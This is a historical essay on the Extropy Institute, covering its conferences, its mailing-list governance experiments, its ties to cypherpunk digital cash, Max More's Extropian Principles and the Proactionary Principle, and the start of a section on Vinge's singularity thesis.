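Sources disagree about when the Extropy Institute began. Its last president wrote in its closing letter, *Next Steps* (2006), that More and Bell had formed it in 1990. But the magazine announced the launch only in issue 9, together with version 2.0 of the Principles. The next issue of *Extropy* came out in 1993, and More signed version 2.01 of the Principles, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, as the institute's executive director on 7 August 1992. The public launch was therefore probably in late 1991 or 1992. The founders may have agreed on an institute in 1990 and taken a while to set it up.

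In early 1995 the institute had only about 360 paid-up members, and its office was an upstairs room in More's apartment in Marina del Rey. Membership cost Americans $40 in 1996 and $30 in 1997, with $5 off for students. Members got a newsletter, *Exponent*, and discounts on conferences and back issues. At the 1996 rate, 360 members would have brought in $14,400 a year, hardly enough for one salary. More admitted to McClellan that the institute was "just scraping by".

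The press gave the extropians far more attention than one would expect from those numbers. *Wired* ran a long profile by Ed Regis, "Meet the Extropians", in October 1994. Regis knew the field well, and the extropians recommended his book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* to newcomers.

McClellan's story followed in March 1995. He had spent a Sunday with the Los Angeles group, which met in a member's apartment to discuss money. They talked about a book, courses in future studies and a cable news programme that would report only advances, which McClellan compared to Soviet bulletins on tractor production. He described the members' T-shirts, new names and handshake, which ended in a leap towards the stars. One member, Regina Pancake, had come to the movement through cryonics after a car crash. Another, Romana Machado, worked at Apple and had released a free program that hid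 messages inside other files.

McClellan found the group comic but didn't dismiss its ideas. He said that scientists in respectable American laboratories discussed the same things, and that More's calm way of arguing drew listeners in. Six days later the *Ottawa Citizen* printed a shortened version, *Up, up and away*, which mentioned uploaded minds and "an end to cellulite".

### The Extro conferences

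The Extropy Institute held five conferences, all in California, and one online meeting. Its own record, *Conferences & Summits*, is the source for the dates, places and speakers.

| Event | Place | Keynote speaker | Keynote title or theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extro 1, 1994 | Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec | "The Age of Robots" |
| Extro 2, 1995 | Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky | "Why Freud was the First Good AI Theorist" |
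| Extro 3, 1997 | San Jose | Eric Drexler | "How to be Cautious and Conservative" |
| Extro 4, 1999 | Berkeley | Max More | "Utopias, Dystopias, and Extropy" |
| Extro 5, 2001 | San Jose | Ray Kurzweil | "The Singularity Is Near" |
| Vital Progress Summit, 2004 | Online | Thirteen, including Minsky and Kurzweil | Reply to a US bioethics report |

Minsky was one of the founders of AI research, and Kurzweil was an inventor who wrote bestsellers about the future of computing. The conference programmes mixed prominent figures like them with the movement's regulars. At Extro 1, Merkle spoke about cryonics and cryptography, Bell spoke about why anyone should respect the law, and a panel discussed how extropians could avoid becoming dogmatic. FM-2030 spoke at Extro 2. Extro 4 was largely about biology, and established researchers such as Cynthia Kenyon and Judith Campisi explained their work on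 ageing.

Machine intelligence came up repeatedly. At Extro 3, Minsky, Hanson, Merkle and two others discussed whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity. Extro 5 had a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the speakers, and his Singularity Institute was one of the sponsors.

The organizers also grew more worried about opponents. They had advertised Extro 2 as "a spirited celebration of humanity's limitless potential". Six years later they called Extro 5 part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against people who wanted to restrain technology, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy. The 2004 summit, a two-week online debate, was a response to *Beyond Therapy*, in which President Bush's bioethics council questioned using medicine to enhance healthy people. The institute scheduled a second summit for 2005, but its closing letter mentions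 only the first.

### A private mailing list

Most extropians outside California took part in the movement through an email list. More (1996) recalled, in a reply to a subscriber, that the programmer Perry Metzger had started the list and very soon turned it over to others.

The mailing list probably began in 1991. Harry Shapiro, its administrator in 1993, ended his messages with the line "Private Communication for the Extropian Community since 1991", as in *The mysterious mailing list (fwd)* (1993). More (1999), writing from memory, put the start in "1991 or 1992".

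Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the institute, wrote in *List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) that the list had a written charter with rules on etiquette and discipline, and that in its early years most subscribers already knew one another in person. Nobody could forward a message to an outsider without its author's permission. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, suggested two advantages of this rule. People could speak without worrying that their employers would hear of it, and some thought they could share copyrighted articles because sending them to a private list wasn't publishing. Max More confirmed that the first had been a consideration. He doubted the second, though he thought it sounded like Metzger.

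Burch also remembered the list as open only to institute members and other paying subscribers. That can't have been so from the start, because in September 1993 Ray Cromwell (1993), a student who had written most of the list's software, was still describing a subscription fee as a proposal. He estimated that each user cost the institute $5 to $10 a year, because it had to pay a commercial provider for computing time, disk space and mail.

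Cromwell proposed that each subscriber receive an account of electronic money in return for the $5 to $10. Subscribers would spend it on digital postage for their messages and on other list operations. They could also trade it among themselves, and it would be backed by the list's services, which it could always buy. Cromwell called this an idea "on the table".

### Markets, courts and quotas

Tim May, a retired Intel physicist, was among the most active writers on the extropians' mailing list until he left in January 1994. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996), he recalled that for most of 1993 the list had more posts each day than the busy cypherpunks list, to which he also belonged. Subscribers complained about the volume and the quarrels. Many of them believed that markets and voluntary rules could replace much of government, and they tried the same ideas on their own list.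 May is the best witness to these attempts, and his *Experiments on Mailing Lists* (1997) gives the fullest account of them.

The simplest device was a filter. A subscriber could send the command "::exclude user", followed by an address, and the computer would stop forwarding him that person's messages. He could also exclude whole topics. May had recommended the software to the cypherpunks in *Options for Speech on Cypherpunks* (1993), writing that it made for a more civil experience. The software also used a lot of computer time, which was one reason for the fee.

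A reputation market called HEx came next. Subscribers received play money in units called "thornes", named after the man who got most of the code running. They could buy shares in a person's reputation, a claim about the future or a general topic. Readers would bid up the shares of people they thought well of, and everyone else could use the prices to decide whose messages to read.

May showed how badly this could go by using his own thornes to buy shares in himself, which raised their price. He then paid another subscriber $15 for unused thornes and bought more shares. When he left the list, he had the largest portfolio on the exchange. This was partly because the market was so small that $15 could move it. Another problem was that no event ever settles what a reputation such as "tcmay" is worth. Bets on Hanson's idea futures pay out when the facts come in, so a trader who pushes the price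 away from the truth can expect to lose money to someone better informed.

The third experiment was private justice. Some extropians favoured polycentric law, a system in which competing private bodies make and enforce rules in place of a single state. Bell had written about the idea in the magazine. On the list, subscribers with a grievance could file suit with a protection agency, which might order its own clients to stop posting. But an agency could have just one client and did not have to recognize anyone else's judgments. May founded an agency with himself as its only client, so no one else's judgments bound him.

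He concluded that these schemes, and an attempt to limit how many messages each person could write, were worse than the problem. Subscribers filled the list with arguments about how to design them, then tested the loopholes, and the quarrels became more vicious. He still found the experiments interesting and wanted someone to write them up. They were not a fair test of private law in general, since all anyone stood to lose was a place on a mailing list. But they do show how much work people have to do before a legal system can settle any disputes, beginning with deciding whose rulings bind whom.

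The list then went quiet. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (1994), a weekly report that a subscriber forwarded to the cypherpunks, recorded 24 messages from 21 people, about three a day. By January 1996, May was hearing that the list got less than one message a day.

May blamed the list's decline on the subscription fee, which he thought had driven many people away. It may well have, but the list had also lost May and Metzger, both prolific writers, by early 1994, and May had heard that extropians were putting more of their energy into the magazine. After he left, he relied on friends for his figures. In March 1995, McClellan described members posting "vast transhumanist tracts on a nightly basis" and another 500 people following the list besides the paid-up members, which is hard to reconcile with a list that was close to dead. Traffic may have recovered for a time in between, or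 the members McClellan met may have been remembering 1993.

### The cypherpunks and digital money

The cypherpunks wanted to protect privacy from governments and companies by writing and spreading encryption software. Their mailing list began in October 1992 and had more than 700 names on it by April 1994, according to May (1994), in *Level of Discourse on the Cypherpunks List*. May, Metzger, Cromwell, Shapiro and Hal Finney all belonged to both groups. They shared an interest in money that no government could trace or inflate. In "Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash", in *Extropy* 10, Finney explained the cryptographer David Chaum's method for making money untraceable. In the simplest version, a customer picks a random serial number *x*, disguises it by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *r* is another random number and *e* is part of the bank's public key, and sends the result to the bank.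 The bank charges the customer's account and signs by raising what it received to a secret power *d*, which gives *x*ᵈ·*r*. The customer divides by *r* to get *x*ᵈ, the bank's signature on a number the bank has never seen. (All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large fixed number.) When a shop later hands in the number and signature, the bank can check that the signature is valid and that nobody has spent *x* before, but it can't tell which customer withdrew the money.

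Chaum's cash still needs a bank. *Extropy* 15 carried articles on who should issue money, one by the economist Lawrence H. White and one by More on Friedrich Hayek's proposal for competing private currencies. In issue 16 Nick Szabo described "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically, somewhat as a vending machine releases a drink when it takes a coin. In 1998 Wei Dai proposed b-money, a currency without a bank, whose users keep the record of who owns what and create new money by solving computing problems. The paper that introduced Bitcoin in 2008 cites b-money, and Finney received the first Bitcoin payment. Extropians therefore have a fair claim to a part in Bitcoin's prehistory, as do the cypherpunks, on whose list Dai announced his proposal.

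### The open list and its rules

In July 1996 the list moved to a new server, and David McFadzean took over as administrator. More (1996) marked the move by posting *The Extropian Principles* for newer subscribers, and told them that messages were now going into a public archive. Burch later dated the change to about 1995, but More was writing the week it happened. The list also became free at about the same time. Around the end of the year May heard that volume was back to about 40 messages a day. It's hard to say whether the list revived because it was free, because it was public, or because many more people were getting internet access.

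New subscribers received a long welcome message, which McFadzean (1996) reposted that October. It included a ban on insults, a request to mark messages with prefixes such as "PHIL" or "SCI", and recommendations of books by Drexler, Moravec and Simon. The term "private legal code" was still used, but it now referred to a plain hierarchy in which the administrator acted as judge and an adjudicator heard appeals.

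Under one rule, the list was "not a forum for debating the basics". Anyone who argued for socialized medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, should expect others to refute him and eventually ignore him. The welcome message quoted Finney, who called it a waste of time to tell extropians that governments are good for people or that death is desirable. Such a rule saves a group from repeating the same arguments, but it also makes the archive a poor place to look for the best case against extropian views.

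In August 1998 the institute adopted new rules, which Burch drafted as a formal procedure:

1. Any subscriber, or any two directors of the institute, could make a complaint. It had to identify the offending message and certify that the complainant had tried in good faith to settle the matter privately.
2. The institute would try to resolve the dispute by writing to the people involved.
3. If that failed, it would either remove the offender or tell the complainant that it would take no action.
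4. The losing side could appeal to a panel of institute members who were not directors or officers, if enough volunteers came forward. The panel's decision was final.

All this was a courtesy, since the institute declared itself the owner of the list and kept the right to remove anyone at any time without notice. Five years after the experiment with competing courts, the extropians had settled on control by a single owner. Libertarians could readily accept this because subscribers were free to leave and start another list.

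The rules didn't satisfy More for long. In June 1999 he proposed shutting down the main list while the institute reconsidered its purpose, or at least renaming it, because it lacked the "quality and civility" he wanted. In *New horizons for the Extropians list* (1999) he imagined separate forums for technology, philosophy, politics and other subjects. He also admitted that Extro 4 was taking all the time he had for the institute. The list carried on under its old name until 2003, when extropy-chat replaced it.

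### Who took part, and what survives

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a searchable copy of the public archive, which contains about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors. The messages date from the summer of 1996 to 2003, an average of about 50 a day.

Most of the messages from the years before that are unavailable to outsiders. More (1996) told a subscriber that there was no archive of the first five years. When Yudkowsky learned of this in June 1999, he compared the loss, in capital letters, to the burning of the Library of Alexandria (Yudkowsky, 1999). "Eliezer, relax!" More replied, adding that he had kept practically all of the messages himself and believed that at least two others had too. Outsiders know about the early messages largely from the magazine and from people like May who described the list elsewhere. For instance, May mentioned on the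 cypherpunks list that the programmer Eric Raymond had challenged him among the extropians to read up on paganism and witchcraft and then judge whether they were rational.

This gap makes it difficult to say who the extropians were. Popular accounts list well-known members. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats a list from Wikipedia that includes Julian Assange, Minsky, Drexler and Kurzweil. Maxwell Tabarrok's *a double feature on the extropians* (2023) also names Minsky and Drexler, along with Finney, Dai and Szabo, whom it calls the likely candidates for Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. These accounts don't distinguish people who argued on the mailing list every week from people who read it occasionally, wrote for the magazine or gave a talk.

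Dated messages confirm that several of these people took part in the list. Yudkowsky wrote to it often, as did Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist. In a reply to Yudkowsky in September 1999, Sandberg said that Sweden's transhumanist association had also begun as a mailing list. Brian Atkins (1997), who later helped Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute, was posting by December 1997. Bostrom posted a message about race in 1996 that caused a scandal when it resurfaced in 2023. McFadzean's welcome message identifies Finney as a member of the list, and More's proposal of June 1999 refers to Hanson's suggestions for improving it.

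There is much less evidence that Minsky, Kurzweil and Moravec were members. The institute's records show that all three spoke at its conferences and that Moravec also wrote for the magazine. Drexler also spoke at the conferences and wrote for the magazine. None of this shows that any of them joined the discussions on the mailing list, though they might have posted during the years when it was private. Szabo wrote four pieces for the magazine and spoke at Extro 5, so he clearly belonged to the circle, however often he posted.

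*The Subculture*, a chapter on the movement in a history of Bitcoin, wrongly counts the physicist Richard Feynman among the magazine's subscribers. He died in February 1988, about six months before the first issue.

### The closure of 2006

On 3 May 2006 Natasha Vita-More, the institute's president and Max More's wife, told the list that the board had voted unanimously to close. In *ANNOUNCE* (2006) she wrote that the institute considered its mission "essentially completed", having developed a philosophy of transhumanism, encouraged debate about improving the human condition and built a culture of activists. Its website would become a library of the movement's history.

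*Reason*, a libertarian magazine whose science correspondent had spoken at the institute's events, praised its "hard ground-breaking intellectual work" in *Extropy Institute Closes*. The life-extension site Fight Aging! treated the closure announcement, with some justification, as a formal acknowledgment of what had already happened. The last Extro conference had taken place five years earlier, the institute's printed magazine had ended ten years earlier, and Bostrom and David Pearce's World Transhumanist Association had been organizing transhumanists since 1998. The mailing list continued without the institute.

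José Cordeiro, a board member, later gave a reason that the announcement had left out. He wrote in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* that the institute had "little financial support" and had been too far ahead of its time. Lack of money is a more convincing explanation than a completed mission, because Vita-More's letter declaring the mission complete also set out a new one. This was a campaign for More's "Proactionary Principle", which More meant as an answer to the precautionary principle that opponents of new technologies often invoked.

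## The Extropian Principles and their politics, 1990 to 2004

The Proactionary Principle was the last of Max More's attempts to write down what extropians stood for. He first published the main one, *The Extropian Principles*, in 1990 and was still revising it in 2003. He asked the mailing list for comments on his drafts but kept the final say. The movement had no other agreed doctrine, so these revisions are the best evidence of what it officially wanted and how that changed.

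### Five principles become seven

A list compiled by the subscriber Harvey Newstrom includes two versions from 1992, one from 1993, version 2.6 from 1995 and version 3.0 from 1998. More himself dated 2.6 to January 1996. It had five principles, whose initials spelled BEST DO IT SO:

1. Boundless Expansion: more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an unlimited lifespan, an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and expansion into the universe.
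2. Self-Transformation: moral, intellectual and physical improvement through reason and experiment, including changes to the body and brain.
3. Dynamic Optimism: expecting good results and working for them, without waiting for God or the state to provide them.
4. Intelligent Technology: using science to overcome the limits that biology, culture and environment impose.
5. Spontaneous Order: coordinating society through markets and other voluntary arrangements, without central direction.

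In *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998), a message to the mailing list, More announced a draft with seven principles and a style he hoped would feel "more sober". The finished text, More's *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), kept Self-Transformation and Intelligent Technology under their old names. Dynamic Optimism became Practical Optimism because subscribers had trouble explaining "dynamic" and More wanted to stress action. Rational Thinking, previously part of Self-Transformation, became a separate principle. The remaining changes affected what extropians hoped for and how they thought society should work. The table also includes the last version, More's *Principles of Extropy* (2003).

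| | 2.01 (1992) | 2.6 (1996) | 3.0 (1998) | 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principle | Boundless Expansion | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| Lifespan | "unlimited" | "unlimited" | "indefinite" | "open-ended" |
| Ultimate aim | "infinite existence" | "advancing without end" | "advancing without end" | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" |
| Social order | Spontaneous Order | Spontaneous Order | Open Society, Self-Direction | Open Society, Self-Direction |

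More explained in October 2000 that "Boundless Expansion" had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, "a 'pave over the universe' image", and that the new name emphasised improvement. Subscribers had discussed alternatives since 1996. Tom Bell had suggested "limitless improvement", which would have made the initials spell SO LIBIDO. More was wary of that, and he rejected "boundless evolution" because evolution need not improve anything. But he changed the heading more than the aim. The one-sentence summary in version 3.0 still ended with expansion into the universe. The summary dropped this only in 2003, and the longer text still favoured migration into space.

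The change from "unlimited" to "indefinite" made the promise about lifespan easier to defend, because it now meant a life with no fixed end rather than one that never ends. Someone who didn't age but had a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year would live about 1,000 years on average, but could die in any year. More also removed "immortality" from his list of technological goals, along with the passage where he named biostasis and uploading as ways to conquer death.

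Version 3.0 also dropped the Singularity. In version 2.6 More had written that accelerating development was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a Singularity, but version 3.0 keeps only the remark about acceleration. This fits his statement there that the principles deliberately specify no particular beliefs or technologies. It doesn't mean that extropians had stopped expecting a Singularity. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) cites a poll of extropians from early 2002 in which the average date for the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future was 2017, and only 21% expected no such event. By 2003 More had also dropped artificial intelligence from his list of transforming technologies, though "intelligent agents" stayed. Someone who read only that version would not have learned that many extropians expected machines to overtake people.

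Some members missed the old style. Walker (2000), who had been chanting the old principles for years, complained in *v2.5 vs v3.0* that the new ones lacked "grit" and sounded politically correct. "PRACTICAL optimism is not going to get us into space," she wrote, "and that is the focus of my life."

### What the principles value

In version 2.6 of the principles, More defined extropy as a measure of eight things, including intelligence, energy, diversity and growth. But he gave no units for these and no way to decide how much added diversity would make up for a loss of energy. In 1998 he dropped energy and growth from the definition, and in 2003 he called extropy "only" a metaphor. The principles therefore never included a way to add up the value of an outcome.

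The Principles describe growth as good for the person who grows, who becomes wiser, healthier and freer. They also describe it as good because it continues the process that led from mindless matter to brains, a process More wanted extropians to "sustain and quicken". Future people don't count separately in either case, as they would on the total view, and More showed no interest in maximizing their number. In *Order Without Orderers* (1991), an essay from issue 7 of *Extropy*, he expected transhumans to have fewer children and proposed ending tax subsidies that encourage large families. He also rejected coercion for "the good of the whole", which someone who ranked outcomes by total well-being would at least have to consider.

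The principles don't amount to a person-affecting view either. If the growth of intelligence is good in itself, the end of all intelligent life would be a loss even if nobody survived to regret it. Max More could have argued from this that preventing extinction should come before almost everything else, but he did not do so in versions 2.6, 3.0 or 3.11. His rule that people should judge risks for themselves would let someone take a dangerous drug alone, but it doesn't settle what to do about a risk that everyone shares.

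Extropians had a selfish reason to care about the distant future, because people who expect to live for centuries will have to live with the damage they do. In version 2.6 of the Principles, Max More predicted that much longer lives would encourage intelligent management of resources and the environment. In *Order Without Orderers* he also argued that long lives would make people more honest. He cited the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which a strategy called Tit-for-Tat did best by cooperating first and then copying its partner's previous move.

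Suppose someone who cheats a partner gains 2 once but loses 2 at every later meeting, because the partner never trusts them again. If each meeting has a probability *w* of being followed by another, the expected number of later meetings is *w*/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worthwhile only if 2 is greater than 2*w*/(1 − *w*), so *w* must be below one half. At *w* = 0.9, the cheat gains 2 and can expect to lose 18. Longer lives would raise *w*. But this gives people a reason to cooperate only with those who can retaliate, and ordinary humans might have no way to retaliate against posthumans.

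### Endless growth and finite resources

"Resource limits are not immutable," More wrote in version 2.6. He took his argument from the economist Julian Simon, whose *The Ultimate Resource* was among the ten books More recommended first. Simon held that people want the services a material provides, such as carrying electricity, more than the material itself. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people search for more of it, use less, recycle it or switch to a substitute such as glass fibre. Simon called the ingenuity that finds these solutions the ultimate resource, and argued that a larger population has more of it.

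To back his view, Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, after inflation. They did, and Ehrlich paid him about $576. One decade proves little, since Ehrlich would have won the same bet had it begun in 2000. Simon's mechanism also depends on prices, and nobody charges for polluting the air. More's remedy was private ownership of the air. But polluted air drifts across millions of properties, and it is hard to see how the owners could bargain with every driver and factory. The nearest working equivalent is tradable pollution permits, which generally depend on a government to limit total pollution.

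Space was the other part of the answer. According to version 2.6, migration there would "immensely enlarge" the available energy and resources. It would do so, but the supply would still be limited. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sun gives off nearly 4 × 10²⁶. If energy use grew by 2% a year, people would need the sun's entire output in about 1,500 years. About 1,300 years later they would need the output of a hundred billion suns, about as many as there are stars in the galaxy, and even light could not reach most of those stars by then. Settlers who can't travel faster than light can expand their territory only in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed, and steady percentage growth in energy use would eventually overtake that expansion.

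Endless growth in the use of resources is therefore impossible. Progress in More's later sense has a better chance, because a civilization can learn to do more with the same energy. When a subscriber objected that the phrase "economic growth" assumed capitalism, More replied that it meant only an increase in total measurable output, however people organized the economy. Better medicine can raise output without using more copper. But a fixed amount of matter can store only so much knowledge, so anyone who expects improvement "without end" must assume endless new resources or explain how finite ones could be enough. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose *Infinite in All Directions* was also on More's reading list, had argued that life could last forever on a finite store of energy by thinking ever more slowly as the universe cooled. In 1998, the year of version 3.0, astronomers found that the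 expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes Dyson's plan much harder.

In his 1991 essay, More doubted that space migration would soon relieve crowding on Earth unless birth rates fell sharply or leaving the planet became much cheaper.

### Hayek and spontaneous order

More's argument against state control came mainly from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who distinguished an order that someone designs for a purpose (*taxis*), such as a company, from a spontaneous order (*cosmos*), which arises without a designer when many people or things follow rules. Markets and languages are examples of spontaneous order, and More added crystals, biological evolution and the brain. He suggested that socialists make the same mistake about the economy as believers in God make about living things, since both see a complex order and assume that somebody must have planned it.

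Applied to the economy, the argument runs:

1. Good use of resources depends on knowledge scattered among billions of people.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit. A shopkeeper may be good with customers without being able to explain how, so she couldn't tell a planner even if she wanted to.
3. Official statistics contain errors, and the economy has changed by the time planners receive them.
4. Prices get round these problems. If tin becomes scarce its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.
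5. A market with secure property rights therefore coordinates people's plans better than any central authority can.

More then argued that if governments could not plan industry, they could not plan the development of transhumans either. He wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration and repeal the rules on genetic and chemical self-modification.

Hayek's argument is strong against a planned economy but doesn't extend to drug regulation. A regulator can find out whether a drug damages the liver by requiring a trial. That knowledge isn't scattered among the drug's buyers, and its price reflects only how much people want it. More also argued that the agency's caution causes thousands of premature deaths every year by keeping useful drugs from patients. This argument about delay doesn't depend on Hayek's, and it could justify faster approval, or even abolition if the number of deaths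 were large enough.

In August 1996 a different weakness came up on the list. Nobody had designed the system of nation-states, so governments might be spontaneous orders too. More replied that governments result from "a kind of" spontaneous order without being examples of it, and he doubted that a process full of brutality, accident and false belief deserved the name. Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, was puzzled that More thought accidents and false beliefs were inconsistent with spontaneous order. McCluskey was right about accidents at least, since evolution, one of More's own examples, works on random variation. If spontaneous processes can produce tyrannies, calling an order spontaneous doesn't show that it is good. More needed a further test, such as whether the people in it had consented.

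Four days later More told the list that he would remove "Spontaneous Order" from the principles. He had been considering the change for over a year, because few people understood the term and it might suggest that extropians liked all spontaneous orders. He planned to put "Self-Ownership" in its place.

### Libertarian transhumanism and its critics

In *The Extropian Creed*, written in September 2000, Ben Goertzel argued that the extropians were unique in combining technological optimism with libertarian politics, which he called "libertarian transhumanism". He shared much of their optimism and was angry himself when governments restricted smart drugs, but he thought their politics lacked compassion. When he had once suggested on the mailing list that compassion was a universal ethical value, he received mostly abuse and refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand.

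Goertzel's main example was a remark Hans Moravec made to the critic Mark Dery in 1993. Asked what robots would do to society, Moravec said it didn't matter what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". This is poor evidence about the principles, which Moravec didn't write, and Goertzel conceded that he was playing devil's advocate. In version 3.0, More had also described benevolence as a virtue, though he defined it as a disposition to help others, not a duty to sacrifice anything for them. Goertzel's better objection concerned the poor. He found the libertarian argument that unregulated technology will eventually benefit everyone plausible but wrong. He noticed that extropians hardly bothered to make this argument, and wondered how seriously they took it.

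James Hughes, who wanted a democratic transhumanism, made a more political criticism. He argued that people who care only about individual liberty have little to offer those who fear that new technology will be unsafe or available only to the rich, and little reason to build solidarity between posthumans and everyone else. He thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians partly because it required no collective action, since an extropian could just keep up with technology and hope to be among the survivors. He added that the state funds much of science, so a campaign to defend research would force extropians into ordinary politics.

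Open Society, the principle that replaced Spontaneous Order, is a partial answer to this criticism. Hughes dates version 3.0 to 2000, but More finished it in 1998, before either critic wrote, and under pressure from his own subscribers. His first draft that September had strengthened the case for markets. Dan Fabulich, a subscriber, objected that an extropian might reasonably prefer some moneyless way of allocating resources. More defended the pro-market principle as one thing that distinguished extropianism from other kinds of transhumanism. Two days later he admitted that central allocation might conceivably turn out better one day, and promised to revise the principles if it did. By 11 October he had decided that markets would no longer be an essential part of the principles, though he still thought they usually worked best. He now considered a moneyless system compatible with the principles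 if it worked, but not "a Stalinist transhumanism".

The new principle owes more to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that institutions should remain open to criticism and that reformers should change them piece by piece. In version 2.6 More had listed democracy, along with tribalism and feudalism, among the systems people were leaving behind as they moved towards a network of autonomous individuals. In version 3.0 he removed that passage, endorsed the rule of law and treated government as a means to happiness and progress. The other replacement, Self-Direction, was first called Self-Ownership. More renamed it after Fabulich objected that ownership was a political idea. It concerns self-control, responsibility and clear purposes as much as rights.

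A social democrat could accept More's summary of Open Society but would have trouble with the longer text under Self-Direction, which rules out coercion even to protect people from themselves. The revision also did not change many members' politics. In 2000, Goertzel quoted the new wording and still concluded that most extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. In the 2002 poll, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

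Transhumanism itself implies some politics, such as opposing a ban on scientific research, but that is far less than opposing the welfare state. When Nick Bostrom drafted a statement in March 1998 calling transhumanism "politically neutral", Tom Bell objected that transhumanists would have to condemn a movement that banned scientific research. Bostrom offered to revise the line.

### Danger in the principles

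More reserved his most heated writing about danger for people who warned of it. In version 2.6 he attacked "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe" and accused it of trying to strangle human evolution. He also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", provided that nobody stifled progress or cringed before the unfamiliar. These positions are compatible if environmentalists were wrong about the facts and some other danger was real, but More didn't say what that danger was. *Engines of Creation* was among his first ten recommended books, but the principles include none of Drexler's warnings about replicators.

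In version 3.0 of the principles, Max More removed the attack on environmentalists and added that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences, so extropians should be "radical in intent but cautious in approach". He still gave no method for deciding how much caution a technology needs. According to Hughes, members of the Extropians mailing list generally dismissed possible catastrophes as easy to fix or worth the risk. The Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom and others began drafting in 1998, did mention extinction.

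### The Proactionary Principle

Max More finally proposed a method in 2004, after the institute's online summit. *The Proactionary Principle* was a response to the precautionary principle, which had entered many environmental treaties. The stronger form of the precautionary principle, from the Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", even if science has not established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weaker form, which applies only to serious or irreversible damage and says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures.

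More objected that the precautionary principle assumes the worst about new technology and ignores both natural dangers and the harm that restrictions do. His alternative had seven rules:

1. Freedom to innovate is valuable, so anyone who proposes a restriction must prove the case for it.
2. Judge risks by the available science, not by popular perception.
3. Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.
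4. Treat natural and technological risks alike, and count the benefits of technology in full.
5. Count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology, and the risks of whatever would replace it.
6. Consider restrictions only if the possible harm is severe and has a significant probability, and keep them in proportion.
7. In choosing among restrictions, put human life before other species, human health before the environment (within reason) and immediate threats before distant ones. Prefer the measure with the highest expected value, giving priority to more certain threats and to lasting damage.

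Chlorine in drinking water, which More mentions, shows how the rules work. Chlorine kills germs but reacts with traces of plant matter to form by-products that may cause cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chlorination saves 200 lives a year in a large city, with a 10% chance that the by-products kill 20 people a year. On the Wingspread wording, the by-products raise a threat of harm, so the city should take precautions and the waterworks must prove that its water is safe. If the city banned chlorine in response, it would prevent 2 expected deaths a year (0.1 × 20) and cause 200.

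Under More's rules, the germs come first because they are a proven threat, and the 200 deaths count as a harm caused by the ban. The city might still filter out more of the plant matter before adding chlorine, which would be proportionate because it reduces the cancer risk and keeps the protection against germs.

This result is sensible, but a careful defender of precaution could reach it too. A ban on chlorine would threaten public health, and it would not be cost-effective in the Rio sense. More claimed that every version of the precautionary principle was inadequate, though most of his objections apply only to the strong one. He also accused the principle's supporters of illegitimately shifting the burden of proof, then placed it on them. His most useful point was about costs that are easy to overlook. Econlib (2007) identified the underlying idea as opportunity cost, the value of what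 people give up by choosing something else. Kevin Kelly similarly wrote on his blog, The Technium, that the calculation must also include the costs of doing nothing.

The rules work less well for a very large but unlikely disaster. A technology with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 6.4 billion people alive in 2004 would have an expected loss of 6.4 million lives, without counting future generations. A decision by expected value would favour restricting it unless its benefits were enormous. But the third rule puts hypothetical threats behind proven ones, and the sixth excludes risks without a "significant" probability, so a regulator who followed the rules in order could dismiss the danger without calculating the expected loss. More also preferred compensation and repair to prohibition, and praised the common law for making people pay for the injuries they cause, but nobody would be left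 to pay or receive compensation after an extinction.

*The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005), a draft More posted to the mailing list the next year, expanded the principle's seven rules to ten. He now wanted decisions to be open to everyone they affected, with disinterested experts to reduce bias and a date for reconsidering each decision. He kept the priority for proven threats and the requirement of a significant probability.

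## Models of uploads, runaway intelligence and space settlement, 1993 to 1998

In the 1990s extropians gave a good deal of thought to hypothetical threats, which the Proactionary Principle later ranked behind proven ones. On the mailing list and in *Extropy* they asked what would happen if machines overtook people, if workers could copy themselves, or if rival groups raced to settle the galaxy. Robin Hanson, who had studied physics and economics and spent nine years in AI research, did the most careful of this work. Much of it concerns the risk, which More's principles hardly address, that competition will favour agents whose values nobody would have chosen.

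### Vinge on delay and confinement

Vernor Vinge was a novelist who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA symposium, began from Good's intelligence explosion but allowed for several ways to set one off. Researchers might build a computer that was "awake" and more intelligent than any human. A large network might wake up together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

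Vinge expected progress to speed up abruptly. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals over many generations, while humans can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals, and that nobody could foresee what would come next.

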